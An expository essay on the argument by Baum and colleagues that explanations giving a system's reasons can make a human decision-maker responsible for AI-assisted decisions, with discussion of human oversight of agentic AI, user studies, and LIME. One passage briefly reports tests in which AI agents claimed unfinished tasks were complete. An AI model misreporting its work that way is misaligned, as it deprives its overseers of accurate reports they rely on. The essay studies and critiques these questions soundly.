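# Reason-Giving Explainable AI and the Responsibility Gap: The Argument of Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith

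## The responsibility gap and the case for a human decision-maker

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that a person who decides with the help of an AI system often needs an explanation of the system's recommendation in order to bear moral responsibility for the decision. They add that the best explanation for this purpose is usually one that gives the system's reasons.

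Baum and colleagues focus on decision support systems, which recommend a decision and leave the final choice to a person. Employers use such systems to sort applicants, and courts use them to estimate how likely a convict is to reoffend. Many run on neural networks, and even the people who built a network usually cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Research in explainable AI (XAI) tries to make such outputs understandable. Writers on ethics had long demanded explanations for the sake of trust or responsibility, and computer scientists had built many tools for producing them, but Baum and colleagues found little work on whether any particular kind of explanation meets that demand. They try to supply the missing argument, starting from the need to hold someone responsible.

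The four authors, Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith, are philosophers in Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS), a project at Saarland University and TU Dortmund University that combines philosophy, computer science, psychology and law. The project's website now also lists the University of Bayreuth. The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, financed the project. Its 2019 database entry, *Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS)*, lists a planning grant of €149,900 for April to December of that year, and a later entry lists a full grant of €1,859,990 for May 2021 to May 2024.

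### Herbert and April

Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith use the example of a job application. Herbert, a human resources manager, has to fill an important management post. His software ranks the applicants and puts April, a Black woman, last because of her race and gender. The system can be biased even if it never receives April's race as an input, for example by giving undue weight to her zip code, her university or her hobbies.

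Responsibility for what happens to April can mean several things. Something is causally responsible for a harm if the harm would not have happened had it behaved differently, so even a faulty component can be causally responsible. A person is morally accountable if she is a fitting target of blame or praise, and of accompanying emotions such as resentment or gratitude. If Herbert, with no software at all, rejected April because she is a Black woman, he would be accountable, and she could rightly resent him as well as sue. Answerability is weaker. It is fitting to ask an answerable person for her reasons, and to expect regret if they were bad, but not necessarily to resent her. Baum and colleagues take these definitions from the philosopher David Shoemaker, and they always use "responsibility" to mean accountability.

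If Herbert is removed, the company lets the system screen, rank and reject on its own, and April's application goes no further. The worry is that nobody excluded her, so nobody is to blame. This is a responsibility gap, a term from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias begins with ordinary machines, whose manufacturer tells the operator in a manual what the machine will do, and so hands over control and responsibility. If the machine departs from the manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. A machine that keeps learning in use upsets this arrangement, because neither party can predict its behaviour. In one of Matthias's cases, a self-adjusting lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The gap consists of cases like this, in which nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to assume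 responsibility for them.

Matthias did not usually separate moral from legal responsibility, and the article's opening definition covers both answerability and accountability. Baum and colleagues narrow the gap to accountability, and much of the later argument depends on that choice.

### Why close the gap?

Part of their case concerns incentives. A manager who knows that others can fittingly blame him for a discriminatory rejection has a motive to check it again before he signs it. Baum and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Fehr and Gächter, which is weak evidence about hiring, though the mechanism is familiar. A critic may reply that someone at the developer is always open to blame and will therefore take care. They answer that if only the developer is responsible, many firms can apply the system carelessly, since they face no consequences as long as the product stays on the market. Threatening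 people who are not responsible might also make them careful, but Baum and colleagues expect few readers to find this palatable.

The other part concerns justice to April. If the responsibility gap remains, she is in the same moral position as Berta, who was harmed by a natural disaster and has nobody to blame. Baum and colleagues find this hard to accept because many people set up and used the system that harmed April, while no one contributed to Berta's harm. April should be able to be angry with someone and to demand an apology and amends.

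The contrast is intuitive, but human involvement may matter less than the authors think. People also build bridges, and when a bridge fails even though every engineer worked carefully, it is not obvious that the injured are owed someone to blame. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. But the tragic choices in his title are those in which every option wrongs somebody, and rejecting an applicant for her race is not such a choice.

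A milder objection is that April needs only an answerable person, someone who can admit that the decision was discriminatory and regret it. Baum and colleagues grant that this would help, but they insist that discrimination is offensive in a way that makes resentment fitting, so April should also be able to call for moral sanctions. They concede that the question remains open to debate. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces much of the wider controversy to the same key question of how much attitudes such as resentment should matter in a theory of responsibility. Someone who thinks they matter little will not see a large responsibility gap here.

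### Why blaming the developer often fails

Baum and colleagues accept that someone at the company that built the system, or at the one that bought it, is sometimes to blame, but only indirectly. A person is directly responsible for a decision she makes herself. She is indirectly responsible for an outcome that results from an earlier fault of her own, such as failing to stay informed or to keep control. Nobody at either company made the decision about April, so anyone there is responsible for it only if it resulted from their own earlier fault.

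When many people contribute to a harm, it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Suppose a fully self-driving car kills a pedestrian. The firm that built the car, the supplier of its laser sensors and the company that put it on the road all contributed, as did many employees within each. It is hard to find out who was at fault, and possibly nobody was, for instance if each contribution was harmless by itself and only their combination caused the death. Even when somebody is at fault, a complicated supply chain makes it easy for companies to hide the fault.

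Many contributors will also have failed to foresee the harm through no fault of their own. A developer who wants to test a hiring system for bias against gay applicants often cannot, because the data do not record sexual orientation. Overall statistics may look fine even when the system disadvantages some applicants. In the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!*, Schmidt adds the example of a company that did everything right when buying a system. It chose one that a trusted independent organisation had certified as free of bias, and the bias appears only for a rare combination of race and gender.

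How much this proves depends on how specific the foresight has to be. Nobody could have predicted that the system would rank April last, but anyone who buys hiring software today can know that it may discriminate in ways that tests miss. Arguably, knowingly taking that risk is enough to put the buyer at fault. Baum and colleagues require that someone be able to foresee the particular output. If they required only that someone be able to foresee the general risk, they would find fewer responsibility gaps.

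In their remaining case, which does not depend on ignorance, the system is the least biased one that anybody could build. It still errs in fringe cases, for example to the disadvantage of queer Black women from poor families, and its excellent overall performance is impossible without such errors. The developers did the best they could, so they have done nothing wrong, yet a woman rejected through such an error has suffered discrimination.

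This is the strongest argument against relying on developers, but it also raises a problem for the authors' own remedy. They accept that such a system may be much better than a human decision-maker. If so, a manager who can overrule it will sometimes replace a good recommendation with a worse decision, and other applicants will be worse off so that April has someone to blame.

### Putting a person in the loop

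The remedy is a human in the loop, a person who receives the system's recommendation and makes the decision. (A human *on* the loop only watches a system that decides, and can step in.) Herbert is now back in the loop and can ignore the system's ranking, which makes him a candidate for direct responsibility. To be directly responsible, he must also be in a position to know what he is doing, which is why the authors turn to explanations.

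Matthias had dismissed the remedy in a footnote as "the trivial solution". The example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. That is true of the remote clinic but not of many other uses. A company with plenty of managers may buy hiring software because it saves time and perhaps chooses better. Matthias makes a better objection in the article's conclusion, which is that a person cannot supervise a machine that has an informational advantage over her. Herbert may well be in that position, and Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith must answer that an explanation reduces the advantage.

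A person in or near the loop may also attract undeserved blame. When a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, a human operator was supposed to intervene in emergencies. Baum and colleagues describe the operator as the most salient candidate for responsibility, but not the only one. Being the most salient candidate does not make the operator guilty, though it may be convenient for her employer.

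Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, likewise deny that having a person in the loop is enough for control, since that person may only push a button by reflex when a light goes on. They require that a system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and that its results always be traceable to at least one person. Baum and colleagues doubt that this secures responsibility for fully autonomous systems, and they base their own account on what the decision-maker knows rather than on control. But they think that a human in the loop with good explanations may be one way of achieving meaningful human control.

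*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) poses a more direct challenge. It models these arrangements with tools from the theory of computation and concludes that, in all of them, greater explainability makes responsibility harder to attribute clearly, and vice versa. If that is true in Herbert's case, it is a problem for the 2022 strategy, which relies on explanations to make him responsible. The two claims may still be compatible. After Herbert has questioned a system at length, an outsider may struggle to divide responsibility between him and the system's makers, even though Herbert is more blameworthy for having understood it.

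Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith do not want a human in the loop for every decision. In a driving emergency, there may be no time to hand over to a human, let alone to provide an explanation, and if self-driving cars prove clearly better than human drivers, it may be right to accept the responsibility gap. They also think it is not worth the effort to have a responsible person behind every film recommendation. They would not accept the gap for lethal autonomous weapons, because they consider the stakes too high. Hiring is neither rushed nor trivial, and they think the same is true of a significant number of other decisions.

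Baum and colleagues deny that their argument frees companies from responsibility. They claim only that a human in the loop is one good way of making sure that someone is responsible, and in some contexts perhaps the only one. Developers who could and should have done more may also be indirectly responsible, and Herbert, who sees many recommendations, is well placed to notice that a system is biased. The claim is also about moral responsibility, so the law can still make a company pay without proof of fault, as it can with the registered keeper of a car. This reply is logically sufficient, but in practice a company that wants to deflect blame can now point to an employee, and they offer nothing that would prevent this.

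### AI agents and strict answerability

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that the developers and buyers were responsible all along. On this account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. Kiener calls this answerability strict because it does not require fault. The model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, yet it would be appalling if he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if he can only tell them that he did his best and failed. Strict liability in law is harsher because proof of due care makes no difference, whereas Kiener's driver can avert blame by showing that he was careful.

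On this view, the engineer who trained the system, the tester who missed the bias and the firm that bought the system may all owe April an answer. Each owes it in full, since responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. So Kiener finds an abundance of responsibility where others find a gap. This creates a practical problem, because April cannot question everybody and singling out one person seems arbitrary. Kiener also challenges those who still see a gap to explain what blame would add to a working practice of giving such answers, except where the answers reveal a fault. The reason Baum and colleagues gave in 2022 was that April may fittingly resent someone, but this rests on an intuition Kiener does not share.

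Two years later, Baum and Kiener co-wrote *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) with Markus Langer and Johann Laux. The paper discusses AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps on their own. Its example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every message, she loses the advantage of having an agent, but if she only reviews overall patterns, she learns of some harms too late. Suppose the agent declines meetings all week, each time for a decent reason, and most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision. No single refusal is the mistake, so a human in the loop who checked each one would have no reason to stop it.

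They propose moving much of her work to before and after the agent acts. In advance she writes down what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she checks the record against these norms and revises them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, had already described this role as an "anticipatory" form of being on the loop.

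She is then strictly answerable for harms that her role obliges her to guard against. She may have been unable to foresee that the agent would send one confidential manuscript to the wrong reader, but she is answerable because she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks. If she can justify what happened, or concede the mistake and excuse it, she can't be blamed in the usual way. She can still be blamed if her answer fails, for instance because she never looked at the record. If she did her part and the software did not follow her norms, the provider has to answer.

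Some of the 2022 position remains. There is still an identifiable person with a role, she still works with reasons, and the agent must hand some decisions back to her. But answerability, which Baum and his co-authors argued in 2022 was not enough for April, is the basic form of responsibility in 2026, and it no longer depends on anyone's being able to foresee the particular harm. Baum, Kiener and colleagues write that strict answerability closes the gap on its "accountability dimension", meaning that somebody owes an account. Accountability in the 2022 sense requires a fitting target for resentment, and that gap stays open whenever a careful person's agent does harm.

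The new scheme also covers only one person in charge of her agents, not institutions or groups of agents that negotiate with each other. The authors suspect that present-day agents do not meet its technical requirements, citing tests in which agents reported unfinished tasks as complete. They conclude that high-risk deployments should wait if the requirements cannot be met.

In hiring, the consequence depends on how much the company delegates to the system. If an agent reads applications, writes to candidates and books interviews, Herbert may never get to decide whether to reject April. He does get to decide if the system only ranks candidates, and the 2022 argument for a human decision-maker still applies in that case.

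## Why the decision-maker needs an explanation

With Herbert back in the loop, a person makes the decision about April, but she may still have nobody to blame for discrimination, because Herbert may not know that he is discriminating. Baum and colleagues appeal here to the epistemic condition, a standard requirement in the philosophy of responsibility. A person is morally responsible for an action or decision only if she has sufficient epistemic access to it, which means she must at least be "in a position to know the action under relevant descriptions".

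### What Herbert knows he is doing

Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith follow the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in holding that one action can have many true descriptions. Suppose a woman flips a switch to turn on the light and, through circumstances she could not have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour. Flipping the switch, turning on the light and electrocuting him are three descriptions of one action. She was in no position to know that she was electrocuting him, so she is not directly responsible for the electrocution, though she may be responsible for flipping the switch.

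Suppose Herbert rejects April because the software recommended it, and the recommendation was due to bias. An independent body had accredited the system, so he justifiably believed it was unbiased, and his ignorance is not his fault. He knows he is rejecting April but is not in a position to know he is discriminating against her. So he is not responsible for the discrimination, which is what she wants to hold someone responsible for.

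An explanation can change this. If the system marked April down directly for her race and gender, and the explanation shows this, Herbert can know that rejecting her on this basis is discrimination. Proxies are harder to detect because the explanation may mention only her college, her hobbies and her zip code. Still, Herbert may recognise a historically Black college and a mainly Black neighbourhood, and check how the system rates similar candidates from elsewhere. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recounts how Amazon's internal screening tool learned from ten years of male-dominated hiring data to mark down graduates of all-women's colleges and any résumé containing the word "women's". A recruiter who saw those two features in an explanation would not have needed statistical expertise to recognise the bias.

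Other proxies are less obvious, and the same survey warns that after-the-fact explanations are a particularly unreliable way to audit hiring tools. Baum and colleagues claim only that explanations make it easier to meet the epistemic condition. If Herbert has never heard that such models discriminate, the proxies may not make him suspicious. Someone else may then be indirectly responsible for not preparing him for his job.

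In the proxy case, Herbert learns only that following the recommendation may well be discriminatory, and Baum et al. treat that as enough. But anyone who follows the news already knows that hiring software may discriminate. The explanation must therefore matter because it gives Herbert grounds to suspect *this* recommendation and something definite to check. That is a real advantage, but only one of degree, since he could have had some suspicion without the explanation, whereas the woman at the light switch had none.

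### When Herbert and the system disagree

The second argument uses a fuller version of the story. Near the end of a long selection procedure, Herbert has read the top ten applications himself and put April among his best three, but the system recommends three other people. Herbert has good but not conclusive reasons for favouring April. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. The system may have a bug, or a bias against women of colour. Or it may have detected that people with exactly this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, so that April's merits, taken together, count against hiring her. Without an explanation, Herbert cannot tell which of these is true.

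He therefore cannot weigh the system's reasons against his own, and Baum and colleagues conclude that either choice would be arbitrary. He cannot even pursue his own goals competently, whatever they are. A Herbert who wanted to sabotage the company with a bad appointment would be just as lost. The argument amounts to a dilemma:

1. A recommendation either matches what Herbert would have decided anyway or conflicts with it.
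2. If it matches, or if his own reasons are conclusive, it makes no difference to his decision and is pointless.
3. If it conflicts with his view and his reasons are inconclusive, then without an explanation he cannot tell who is right.
4. If he cannot tell who is right, he is not in a position to know his decision under the relevant descriptions, for example as wronging April or as harming the company.
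5. By the epistemic condition, he is then not directly responsible for it.
6. So without explanations, the recommendation is either pointless or undermines the responsibility that Herbert is there to bear.

Premise 2 needs qualification. If the system tends to make different mistakes from Herbert's, its agreement should make him more confident. The system also saves time for a manager who does not read all the applications himself, which is probably why the company bought the software. Still, Baum et al. are right that a recommendation improves a decision mainly by changing somebody's mind, which requires disagreement.

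One objection to premise 3 is that Herbert could compare his track record with the system's and side with whichever has been right more often. Baum and colleagues concede that this sometimes helps. But the two records may be equally good, and in hiring it is hard to establish a record at all, since it is often unclear whether anyone picked the best applicant. Baum and colleagues might have added that a good overall record is weak evidence of accuracy in judging Black women if few of them have applied.

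Another problem with Premise 4 is that guessing is not always an excuse. If a pharmacist cannot read a prescription, guesses between two likely drugs and poisons her customer, we blame her even though she did not know the drug was the wrong one, because she should have phoned the doctor. Similarly, Herbert could interview April as a fourth candidate, or ask a colleague to read the applications without seeing the ranking. If he could easily have done either but guessed instead, he seems to be at fault for deciding at all.

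Baum et al. suggest in a footnote that nobody can hold Herbert responsible for failing in his professional duty to find the best candidate without unfairness, because the unexplained recommendation undermines his ability to do so. But if a tool prevents him from doing his duty, he also has a reason to stop using it. A better reply is that blaming Herbert for guessing is different from blaming him for discrimination, since any rejected applicant could complain that he guessed. Even this reply has limits, because we blame a drunk driver for the death he causes as well as for the drinking. Herbert's excuse seems to hold only if he had no better option and no particular grounds for suspicion. Surely many managers are in that position, with a deadline and an employer who insists on the software, but the excuse covers fewer cases than the dilemma suggests.

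### Is a reliable system enough?

Some philosophers think that Herbert needs no explanation as long as the system is good. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, describes several versions of this view and rejects them. According to Durán and Jongsma (2021), a doctor can be justified in trusting an algorithm's chemotherapy dose because a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the process. They don't consider a process reliable just because it scores well on tests. A program that inferred criminality from photographs of faces would fail their standard even if it scored well, because experts know that faces don't indicate criminality.

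Krishnan (2020) extends the case to discrimination. We can find bias by comparing outcomes across groups, and correct it without understanding the model. This works less well for April, whose trouble may come from a rare combination of features that does not show up in the overall statistics. Krishnan also thinks that knowing which features a system considered is enough to reconcile its output with one's own judgment. Bjerring and Busch would settle disagreements in medicine more simply. Once AI systems surpass doctors in accuracy and reliability, they argue, doctors have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with the systems'. If Herbert always adopted the system's verdict, the disagreement would disappear, but there would be no reason to involve him in the decision.

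Holm (2023) calls the two sides of the medical debate the Validation View and the Explanation View, and defends the latter. So does Schmidt, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, in later work with Putora and Fijten. Their paper, *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (2025), discusses a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. They argue that even if the prediction is correct and the doctor has good evidence that the system is reliable, he doesn't know that the prediction is correct. Such systems can malfunction, he has no way to check this output, and the stakes are high, so if his belief is true, he is lucky, and knowledge is incompatible with luck. They make this precise with a version of the safety condition, which says roughly that a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong. Their version, Safety\*, requires that the belief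 could not easily be false relative to the doctor's own perspective.

If this is right, the 2022 argument is much stronger. Herbert's second predicament arose only because he disagreed with the system. But even if the doctor has no contrary opinion and the system works perfectly, he is still not in a position to know what the epistemic condition may require him to know. Reliability, which Durán and Jongsma thought sufficient for justified belief, would not be sufficient for knowledge.

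However, the argument may also imply that doctors never know what a blood test shows, since they rely on laboratory results that they cannot check themselves. Few people would accept that. Schmidt and colleagues need to show that opacity prevents knowledge in a way that ordinary dependence on a laboratory does not. The high stakes cannot explain the difference, since blood tests can be matters of life and death too. It is also unclear whether responsibility requires knowledge of the outcome. If a doctor knows only that the cancer will *probably* return and ignores this, we can still blame her.

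In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt*, Schmidt and Steffen discuss a judge who has received a high risk score for a convict and is considering a harsher sentence. Schmidt thinks the judge must understand why the system gave that score, because some of these systems are racially biased. But she also thinks understanding is harder to reach when more depends on the decision. An explanation that is good enough for a trivial choice may not give the judge enough understanding to pass sentence.

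### How people treat advice they disagree with

Buijsman replies to the defenders of reliability that, even if only outcomes matter, an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because a person decides whether to follow its output. In an experiment that Schemmer and colleagues published in 2023, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They could then change their answers after seeing advice from a system that was 86% accurate, and they earned extra money for each correct answer. People without the advice were right 55.5% of the time and people with it 53.9%, because when participants disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

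Professional recruiters made the opposite mistake. Dell'Acqua reported in 2022 on 181 recruiters who evaluated 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Those whose system was 85% accurate spent less time on each candidate, clicked less, and made worse decisions than those whose system was 75% accurate. This is evidence against the view that Herbert only needs a better tool.

A defender of reliability could answer that the hotel-review participants should have followed the system's advice, since they would then have been right 86% of the time. So these results support removing the human as much as they support explaining the system. To support explanations, one has to show that they help people tell good advice from bad.

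The evidence for that is mixed at best. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of used cars, whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. A language model advised them, and the researchers chose the cars so that its advice was correct for 75% of them. Half of the participants also got a short plain-language explanation. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%, but the share of wrong advice that they overruled went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. People who saw explanations made slightly better decisions overall, mostly because they agreed more often with a system that was usually right. Even the most successful group made the right decision only 66.9% of the time, compared with the 75% it would have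 reached by accepting all the advice.

The participants were laypeople pricing cars, and they saw the advice before they had settled on an answer, so the experiment does not exactly reproduce Herbert's disagreement. People also may not read explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), a user study on decision support systems, reports that the researchers had assumed everyone would read the explanations in detail, but found from the data that not everyone did.

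This matters for the 2022 argument because the epistemic condition requires only that Herbert be *in a position* to know. If he ignores a clear explanation on his screen, he still meets the condition and April can blame him, but she has lost the job. Explanations could close the responsibility gap without preventing any discrimination. To prevent discrimination, the prospect of blame would have to make Herbert read the explanations. And if people read an explanation carefully and still cannot spot the error, it is doubtful that the explanation put them in a position to know about it.

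Buijsman admits that the usual explanation methods, such as scores for how much each feature mattered, have done little for people's decisions. This also counts against Krishnan's suggestion that a list of features is enough. Buijsman replies that people who see such explanations are no better at predicting what the system will do next, so they have not understood it. In a few studies, including one from 2025 by de Jong and colleagues, researchers designed explanations for the particular task so that people could easily check the answer. These explanations reduced overreliance and improved performance. An explanation should therefore give Herbert something he can verify, such as a claim about April's work experience that he can compare with her CV.

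Only one of these recent experiments concerns discrimination. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 Americans decide parole cases alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of how biased the AI was, in varying order. On average, a participant's denial rates for Black and white candidates differed by 27 percentage points without AI, 19 with its recommendations and 14 with the chart added.

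The result may only reflect how many decisions the participants made in each condition. They made 8 in the first, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. Someone who decided every case by tossing a coin would show average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points. The observed gaps are very close to these, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers did not matter. They had also generated the charts at random, and the recommendations favoured neither race, so the experiment could not show whether an explanation helps anyone to catch discriminatory advice, which is what Herbert has to do.

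### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Buijsman draws a different conclusion from the same difficulties. He argues that the final decision has to be explicable, and that an opaque system can contribute to an explicable decision if it does not recommend one. He describes a tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty. The doctor orders the tests, reads the results and makes a diagnosis that she can explain without mentioning the AI. In another example, a health insurer's system automatically pays the claims that score well and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI assistance. Every customer whose claim is rejected can then get reasons from the person who rejected it.

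This avoids the dilemma because Herbert never receives a verdict to disagree with. The software might suggest interview questions or a reference worth checking, and he would then decide about April for his own reasons. Baum and colleagues could welcome this, since they allow for other ways of securing responsibility.

The insurance model fits hiring less well. An insurer can pay one claim without refusing another, but a company has a limited number of places on its shortlist. If the system automatically advances candidates who resemble past managers, April may lose her place before Herbert opens her file, even though he can fully explain his own part of the decision. A company that wants software to narrow down hundreds of applicants still needs to know why the software ranks them as it does.

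### Who gets the blame

So far the question has been whom April could *fittingly* blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, ask whom people will in fact blame, and fear that explanations will mislead them. When we blame someone, we often respond to the reasons for which she acted. A system that seems to give its reasons may therefore seem blameworthy, and draw attention away from the company that built it. Studies have found that people blame AI systems that make bail decisions about as much as they blame human judges. Lima and colleagues infer from research on how people judge intentions that explanations would increase this blame, but they did not test this directly.

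They also worry about the people the decisions affect. Suppose the company tells April that two more years of experience would have put her on the shortlist. The explanation seems to give her control over the outcome, so it makes the rejection look like her own failure, even if the system would have rejected her for another reason. Developers could exploit both effects to escape blame. The people who use a system, like Herbert, may also take on responsibility that belongs to its developers, simply because they are closer to the harm.

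Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith can answer part of this. Their explanations go to Herbert before he decides, so they need not suggest to April that she was in control. Blaming the wrong party also does not change who deserves the blame. But their argument from incentives depends on the blame Herbert expects. If everyone around him will say that the software had its reasons, he has less cause to be careful. Lima and colleagues recommend models that people can understand directly and, where only after-the-fact explanations are possible, wording that does not present the algorithm as an agent. An explanation that states the system's reasons, as Baum and his co-authors propose, risks presenting the system as an agent.

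## What a reason explanation contains and how a system could supply one

Baum and colleagues accept that several kinds of explanation could tell Herbert what he needs to know if he interprets them properly. They prefer reason explanations because people already use them to justify advice and settle disagreements. They want software to give Herbert reasons, as a colleague would if she advised against April.

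### Normative and motivating reasons

A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. The fact that vegetables are healthy, for example, counts in favour of eating them. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acts on, and it may be false. In the paper's example, a person eats spinach because she believes it is a good source of iron. It isn't, so no normative reason corresponds to her motivating reason.

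Baum et al. want explanations to report the system's motivating reasons so that Herbert can see its mistakes. Suppose the software misreads April's CV and drops ten years of her career. An explanation that listed only facts in favour of rejecting her would hide the error. If the explanation instead gives the software's motivating reason, that she has little experience, Herbert can check the CV and see that this is false. When the system has made no mistake, its motivating reasons correspond to normative ones, so Herbert loses nothing by being given them.

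Baum and colleagues use the term "motivating reasons" loosely, for information that plays a certain role in determining a system's output, whether or not the system is aware of it. Critics dispute whether software can have motivating reasons. On the loose usage, an explanation must refer to information that actually contributed to the recommendation, "not to confabulations". It need not be complete, since people usually explain an action by one or two relevant reasons, and an explanation of software that uses thousands of inputs can be just as selective.

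### Disagreements of fact and of relation

Herbert and the system disagree about the facts if they represent the world differently. He may believe that April has more relevant experience than the other finalists while the system's data show that she has less, or they may assign different probabilities to the same claim. He can settle this by checking her file.

In a disagreement of relation, Herbert and the system accept the same facts but differ over what those facts count for. They may give a fact different weights, or one may treat it as favouring April and the other as counting against her. They may also disagree about modifiers. A disabler stops another fact from counting as a reason, while an attenuator only weakens it. Enablers and intensifiers do the opposite. If the system predicts that someone with April's strengths will leave soon, that is also a disagreement of relation, and Herbert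 could not discover it by rereading her CV.

An explanation therefore has to state which considerations the system relied on, what role each played and how strong each was.

### The bribe at Yale

Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith show why roles matter with a story based on the American college admissions scandal of 2019. April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and both Herbert and the system have this information. The system treats the bribe as a disabler, so April's Yale degree no longer counts in her favour, and also as evidence that she lacks integrity, which is a reason against her. Herbert, who is described as having low moral character, agrees that the degree no longer counts. But he thinks the bribe shows that April's family is rich and well connected, which would be useful to the company.

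The numbers in this example are not the authors'. April gets 2 points for experience, 1 for languages and 3 for Yale, and she needs 4 to make the shortlist.

| Role of the bribe | Calculation | Score with the bribe | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only disables Yale | 2 + 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Only counts against April (−3) | 2 + 1 + 3 − 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Disables Yale and counts against April | 2 + 1 − 3 | 0 | 6 |
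| Herbert's view: disables Yale, connections count for April (+3) | 2 + 1 + 3 | 6 | 6 |

Now suppose Herbert receives a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed these for automated decisions. Herbert reads that April would have made the shortlist if her mother had not bribed the school. This is true in each of the first three rows, so he can't tell how far he and the system disagree. If the bribe only disables her Yale degree as a reason, he agrees with the system about the degree and has to ask only whether family connections should count. If the bribe only counts against April, the system still gives her credit for the degree, and he thinks it shouldn't. He should then also ask what the bribe shows about her character, since her mother paid it.

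Herbert's row shows another weakness of counterfactuals. His score stays at 6 without the bribe, so the bribe seems to make no difference to him, but it plays two roles in his thinking that happen to cancel out.

A defender of counterfactual explanations could reply that Herbert should also ask what April's score would be if she had not gone to Yale but the bribe remained. It would still be 3 if the bribe only disables Yale as a reason in her favor, but it would fall to 0 if the bribe only counts against her. With enough such questions, he could work out the role of every fact. Baum and colleagues claim only that this takes extra work. They are right, and the extra work matters more as the number of facts grows.

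If Herbert gets the system's reasons directly, he may overrule it because it ignores family connections, or he may come to prefer someone who got into an excellent university without a bribe. Baum et al. hold him responsible in either case.

### Three obstacles

Baum and colleagues see three obstacles to giving reason explanations for a neural network. The network may have no reasoning process, much as a cyclist keeps her balance without working anything out. It may have one that we cannot access because it is spread over a huge number of artificial neurons. Or we may be unable to understand its reasons because they involve too many dimensions, or concepts that we lack.

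If the process is hidden or too complex, Baum et al. propose approximating it. Our explanations of human actions also simplify something far more complicated, and we still find them useful. If there is no process, the network's outputs still depend systematically on its inputs, so we can interpret its behaviour from outside and construct a good enough explanation.

The comparison with people is only partly reassuring, since people also invent reasons for what they did. The reply about missing processes is hard to reconcile with the ban on confabulation. If there is no process to report, an explanation can be accurate only in the sense that it fits the system's behaviour. So at a minimum, the stated reasons should let Herbert predict what the system would do in similar cases.

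### A simpler model near the case

LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, aims at exactly this. It explains one output of a complex model with a surrogate, a simpler model that behaves similarly near the case in question. For April, LIME would create many variants of her application by randomly removing parts of it, and run each through the hiring system. It would then fit a simple model to the results, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

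L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

Here f is the original system and π measures how close a variant is to April's real application. L adds up the squared differences between the outputs of f and g, each multiplied by π, so it is small when g closely matches f near her case. Ω penalizes complexity. In the version Ribeiro and colleagues tested, it is infinite if g uses more than a fixed number of features. The result is a short list of features with weights. In their medical illustration, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

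Such a list can expose a bad model. One program distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy, and LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. Baum et al. mention an image classifier that recognises a "wolf" by the snow in the picture.

But a feature weight does not identify the role a reason plays, because a linear model gives each feature one number and disabling is a relation between two features. In the first row of the table, the bribe only disables Yale. If we fit a linear model to the four combinations of Yale and bribe, counted equally, Yale gets +1.5 and the bribe −1.5. Herbert would wrongly conclude both that the degree helped April and that the bribe counted against her. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a faithful linear explanation may not exist when the original model is strongly non-linear even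 near the case being explained. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

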